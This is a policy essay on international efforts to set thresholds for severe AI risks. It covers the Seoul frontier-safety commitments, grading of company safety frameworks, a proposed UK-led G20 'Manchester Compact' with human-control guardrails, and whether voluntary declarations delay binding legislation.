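Governments have found it easier to agree that AI is dangerous than to agree on thresholds for severe risks. China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU set out to develop shared thresholds in time for a summit in France in early 2025, but China did not join them, according to the law firm Freshfields. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives helping someone make biological weapons and evading human oversight as examples of such risks. The French summit ended without shared thresholds, leaving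 only the ones companies had set for themselves, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its final statement.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to finish that work. Its organizers left out the word "extinction" because it would have put off most of the former heads of state they wanted to sign. They gave examples of possible limits, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but endorsed none of them and left scientists and diplomats to define the limits in talks. The call therefore set a deadline but gave governments no focal point for agreement. With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached the agreement it asked for.

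The Geneva mandate is narrower and took 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both could accept a mandate to draft because it does not yet commit them to the result.

### What the Seoul signatories did

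The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) asked signatories to publish a document by a known date, which is easy to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so by November 2025. One of the three, Zhipu, had by then signed the call for red lines under its new name, Z.ai.

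The frameworks' content was weaker than the response rate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, and peer review is meant to encourage such copying. Low scores are natural in a young field, and the study graded what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

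Some frameworks also leave out the central promise the companies made in Seoul, that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model at all. METR found that four of the 12 frameworks had no conditions for halting development and three had none for halting deployment. METR made this count before Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows its framework, and proposes that companies hire independent reviewers. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to do so. In the assurance game, such a review matters more than another signature because it can raise a rival's confidence. Earlier voluntary promises give less reason for confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies did best on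 measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. A rival can check for a watermark more easily than it can inspect a company's security.

### The Manchester Compact

In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. In September the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he named the proposed agreement and set out four guardrails alongside his principle of human control.

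The first is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks. The last is that the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries.

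The proposal uses two of the mechanisms well. Human control is already close to a focal point, since other governments and some labs have adopted similar wording. Sharing the institute's expertise is orchestration, and it could help countries that have no testing body. The third guardrail would do the most to give labs confidence in one another, so it is the most worth defending in negotiations. The fourth guardrail is too general to settle any dispute.

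The compact lacks a cycle of reporting and revision. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can insist on softer wording for everyone. NATO's experience suggests keeping the wording firm and letting each government publish its caveats instead. A government that would not admit foreign inspectors to its military laboratories could say so, and the others would know what they were relying on. This would not work for every clause. A coalition can manage without German troops in one province, but if a state with a leading lab opted out of a rule against irreversible steps, the rule would protect nobody.

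### Whether declarations delay law

One objection is that a declaration lets politicians claim to have acted, which reduces the pressure for a law with penalties. Britain may be an example. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. Negotiations in the G20 could take years, and their failure would give the government an excuse for not introducing a bill.

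The Seoul commitments, by contrast, are evidence that voluntary measures can help lead to regulation. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) includes two comments made when the companies signed. Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the voluntary ones, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. GovAI describes companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the later laws in California, New York and the European Union. A legislature can more easily require a document that most large developers already publish.

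The frameworks may have made those laws weaker as well as easier to pass. A California senator introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, before the Seoul summit, and the governor vetoed it that September. The law that passed a year later mostly holds companies to frameworks they write themselves. This suggests that the terms of a declaration can limit what lawmakers ask for, though it doesn't show that declarations stop legislation.

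Governments could reduce the danger by giving a declaration an expiry date. If the G20 had not agreed on inspection by the end of 2027, for instance, each signatory would introduce its own bill. Labs that preferred one international standard to 20 national ones would then have a reason to help the talks succeed. Britain could begin drafting now, since the compact doesn't require it to wait.

### Who would decide what the words mean

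Another objection is that without a commander, the strongest party would decide what the intent means. This happened less than one might expect in Afghanistan, where the United States supplied almost half the troops in 2009 but still could not persuade Germany to drop its caveats. But the Americans needed their allies' soldiers, whereas a leading lab can go ahead alone. If the lab decides its automated research is still under human control, that interpretation takes effect before anyone can object.

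A careless lab could also set the standard for the others. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one lab releases a dangerous model, the others can say that a similar release adds little risk, which lowers the common standard even if nobody rewrites it.

The parties could limit both problems by agreeing on examples along with the words, such as a particular kind of automated research that would be a breach and one that would not. They would still need a body outside the leading labs and states to rule on new cases, as the International Court of Justice did for climate pledges. The United States or China might refuse to accept it. Other countries have some bargaining power, however, because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most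 of those chips. Using that power would harm both the Netherlands and Taiwan, especially Taiwan, which depends on American military support.
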